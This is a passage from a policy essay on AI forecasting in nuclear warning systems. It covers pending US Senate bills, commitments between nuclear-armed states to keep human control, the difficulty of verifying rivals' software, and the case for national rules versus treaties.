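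The bill's treatment of warning software is also unclear. Its definition of a "high-consequence" application includes any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications. But the list of uses the secretary must designate mentions only nuclear targeting and launch, which the bill bans anyway, and several conventional uses. A missile classifier or a forecast of intent might therefore be designated only if the secretary judges that it risks "strategic surprise" or "major mission failure". The drafters could fix this by adding warning software to the list.

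Any use on the list would need written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before approval, the department would have to test it in realistic conditions, document its known limitations and failure modes, and prepare a fallback. Congress would receive notice of each new category 15 days before its first use in operations, including who the accountable decision-makers were. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after that first use.

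If the list included nuclear forecasts, then in the invented case the official who approved the 59% model would have had to record that decision in writing, and the armed services committees would have known whom to question. Documenting "known limitations" would also have required disclosing that nobody had tested the model on preparations for nuclear attack.

The bill would require the accountable person to have training, the authority and "practical ability" to stop the system, and access to the basis for its outputs "to the extent technically feasible". Very little of that basis can feasibly be provided for a large model, so this last condition could excuse almost any failure to explain an output. The bill also sets no minimum time for review, so an officer with all the required training and authority could still have only 20 seconds to review an output.

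Gillibrand's bill would also require suppliers of the most significant general-purpose models to report certain security incidents within 72 hours, and vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days. Its examples of such behaviour include deception and unauthorised action, but not badly wrong forecasts that involve no deception. A firm that sells a small classifier or satellite data would probably not have to report anything.

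Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed to the choice of target. This resembles the "blank check" responsibility that some philosophers propose. Under either approach, a commander could be held accountable for an error they had no way to notice. Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal would ban three uses of AI, including nuclear launch and domestic mass surveillance. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from her office, explains that the proposal would reserve the launch decision for the president because nuclear weapons can cause mass destruction. The same reason would justify a rule about the briefing before the decision, but the nuclear part of the proposal covers only launch and detonation.

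### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The Senate committee approved its draft of the whole defence act by 18 votes to 9. Gillibrand, Slotkin and Mark Kelly, who had each introduced an AI bill, voted against it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Their votes are weak evidence of their views on the AI rules, because the draft also authorises two new types of nuclear weapon and well over a trillion dollars in spending.

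By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 8 December negotiators from the two chambers were still working on the final bill and had dropped some provisions on cooperation with Israel (Zengerle, 2026, *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*).

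A text with that date, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the operational test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports", which may be a response to the office's removal of its public reports. None of the June proposals on AI had become law by then. Negotiators can rewrite a provision as well as keep or drop it. A small change, such as removing the exemption for systems that are not weapons, could matter more for warning software than the launch ban.

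### What governments have promised each other

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. This is the broadest such promise by nuclear-armed states and one of the older ones. The word "informing" extends it to warnings, intelligence estimates and lists of options. Britain has separately promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI its strategic systems use.

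The three governments' commitment covers predictions, but that is only part of what is needed. The analyst who put a chatbot's finding about the Chinese ship into a report was a human involved in informing a decision. The governments did not promise that the analyst would have the original evidence, enough time or a tested model, or that anyone would answer for a mistake.

Getting other countries to make the promise also proved hard. The United States included almost the same sentence in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version it opened to other governments that November. Dozens of states endorsed that version. A "blueprint for action" from a conference in Seoul in September 2024 included the sentence again. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

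Two months later, China accepted a narrower statement, in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an important step for two rivals that had hardly discussed the subject, but the statement covers only the decision itself. Either country could let a model produce every warning and forecast its leader sees without violating it. The statement also isn't legally binding, contains no standard for testing, and doesn't include Russia.

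In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on the possible risks of bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications. These systems include the sensors and links that warn of attack, so the resolution also covers AI predictions used in those warnings. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states on such matters, so this one serves mainly as a way for its supporters, most of them without nuclear weapons, to put pressure on nuclear-armed states.

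Talks on conventional autonomous weapons suggest that binding rules are unlikely soon. In November 2026 states agreed to continue those talks but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard for predictions might be a rule that no AI output can count as one of the two confirmations of an attack.

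### Why states can't check one another's software

If China and the United States both adopted that rule, neither could check the other's compliance by satellite. Satellites can photograph missile silos and radars, but a command post looks the same from above whether its screens show separate satellite and radar tracks or a single assessment merged by a model. Installing the model might take an afternoon and leave no trace outside the building.

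Inspectors would have to go inside. They would need a list of every place where software affects warnings. They would also have to confirm that the crew used the program they examined, that the crew used it as the government had described, and that nobody replaced the program after the inspection.

Sampling would not help much. If one of 100 declared systems broke the rule, inspectors who checked 10 at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. If three broke the rule, the chance of finding at least one would be about 27%. Sampling declared systems would never find a violation in a system that the government hadn't declared.

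Inspection would also expose weaknesses that governments want to hide. An adversary could use a model's test results to learn which launches the satellites miss, and a diagram of the model's connections to choose which links to attack first. The inspected state might then be less confident that its forces could survive a first strike, which would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

Cryptography solves a small part of the problem. A government could hand over a hash, a short string computed from a program's file. Even a slight change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. An inspector could later confirm, without reading the program, that it hadn't changed. But the inspector couldn't tell from the hash what the program does or whether the crew relies on a different one.

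### Declarations, test methods and incident notices

States that can't inspect each other can still exchange information. The easiest way is a declaration, though a vague one is weak evidence. If 95% of governments that keep humans in control of nuclear decisions would declare that they do, and 90% of governments that don't would declare the same, the declaration multiplies the odds that a government keeps humans in control by only 1.06.

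A more specific declaration is riskier to fake. A government could state that no learned model processes its radar data between the antenna and the warning officer's screen. Hundreds of engineers and officers would know if that were false, and one of them might tell a journalist, a legislator or a foreign intelligence service. Exposure is much less likely in a country without a free press or an independent legislature. If, hypothetically, 60% of governments that kept the rule would make such a statement, but only 20% of those that broke it, the statement would triple the odds that a government was keeping the rule.

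Governments could also exchange test methods without sharing the systems themselves. American and Chinese engineers could compare ways of measuring how often two sensors give a false alarm together, or of testing whether tired crews notice planted errors. Each side has a selfish reason to help, because it would be the target if the other's warning system failed. The exchange would have to stay general, because an adversary could learn which conditions the tests leave out.

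Concern about software has led the United States and Russia to cooperate on missile warning before. Around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers monitored data from the US missile warning system together at a base in Colorado. No date error started a war, but that is little evidence that the joint monitoring prevented one. In June 2000 the two countries agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

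In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, whenever either event could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty applies regardless of what software produced the warning, so it already covers some false predictions. China is not a party to the agreement. A 1988 agreement added advance notice of long-range missile launches, which gives warning crews a simple way to check sensor readings and model outputs.

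A launch notice helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995, Norway told Russia and other countries that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who raised an alarm that went up to President Boris Yeltsin. An AI system could help by checking every detected launch against the notices a government has received, as long as an official has entered them.

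Governments will be reluctant to report that an AI system has failed, because an adversary could learn from the report how to make it fail again. They lose less by reporting a false alarm that has already caused visible activity, such as bombers moving or starting their engines. The other side will have seen the activity and needs to know that it was a mistake. A useful first agreement could therefore require governments to notify each other promptly whenever a false warning, from any source, changes the readiness of their nuclear forces. They would not need to reveal which model was wrong or why.

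The Senate committee's proposed repository of near misses could serve as the American part of such an arrangement. The committee also asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's efforts to reduce nuclear and space risks with Russia and China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but a briefing doesn't require anyone to negotiate.

### Whether binding rules are worth having

The main argument against a binding treaty is that nobody could verify it, so only honest states would obey. Congress or the newspapers might learn of an American violation, while a Chinese or Russian one could stay secret for decades. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons supports this argument, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Critics can add that a rule written now might block future software that would prevent false alarms.

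This objection is more serious for some rules than for others. Suppose two rivals each have two dangerous false alarms a century, and better testing and separate sensor feeds would halve each state's number. An alarm on either side could start a war that destroys both. Together they would face four such alarms a century if neither adopted the measures, three if one did, and two if both did. A state that acts alone is still safer, so it doesn't need to trust its rival. It loses only the cost of the measures and perhaps some speed.

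A ban on using AI to find an adversary's missile launchers, by contrast, requires the state that obeys to give up a military advantage that its rival may keep. The ban is meant to reassure the rival that its forces can survive, but the rival may not be reassured because it can't see whether the software is gone. Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting is open to the same objection if it is used as the basis for a treaty. As a domestic law, it is meant to keep an untested model from choosing where nuclear weapons fall.

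Some agreements have worked without inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, and both navies largely kept to them. Each could see immediately when the other broke a rule and could respond in kind. States could similarly check whether others kept a promise to report false alarms, at least when an alarm sets forces moving, but they could not check whether others kept a promise about which software a leader's staff consulted.

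Rules on testing, separate sensor feeds and named officials belong first in national law, where legislators and auditors with clearances can check compliance. A state benefits from these rules, and from fail-safe reviews, even if other states don't adopt them. International agreements are better suited to launch notices and messages about false alarms, which the other side can partly check against what it sees. A treaty on human control could still help by giving officials in each country a reason to refuse to bypass that control, but it would not let governments verify what a rival's computers were doing.
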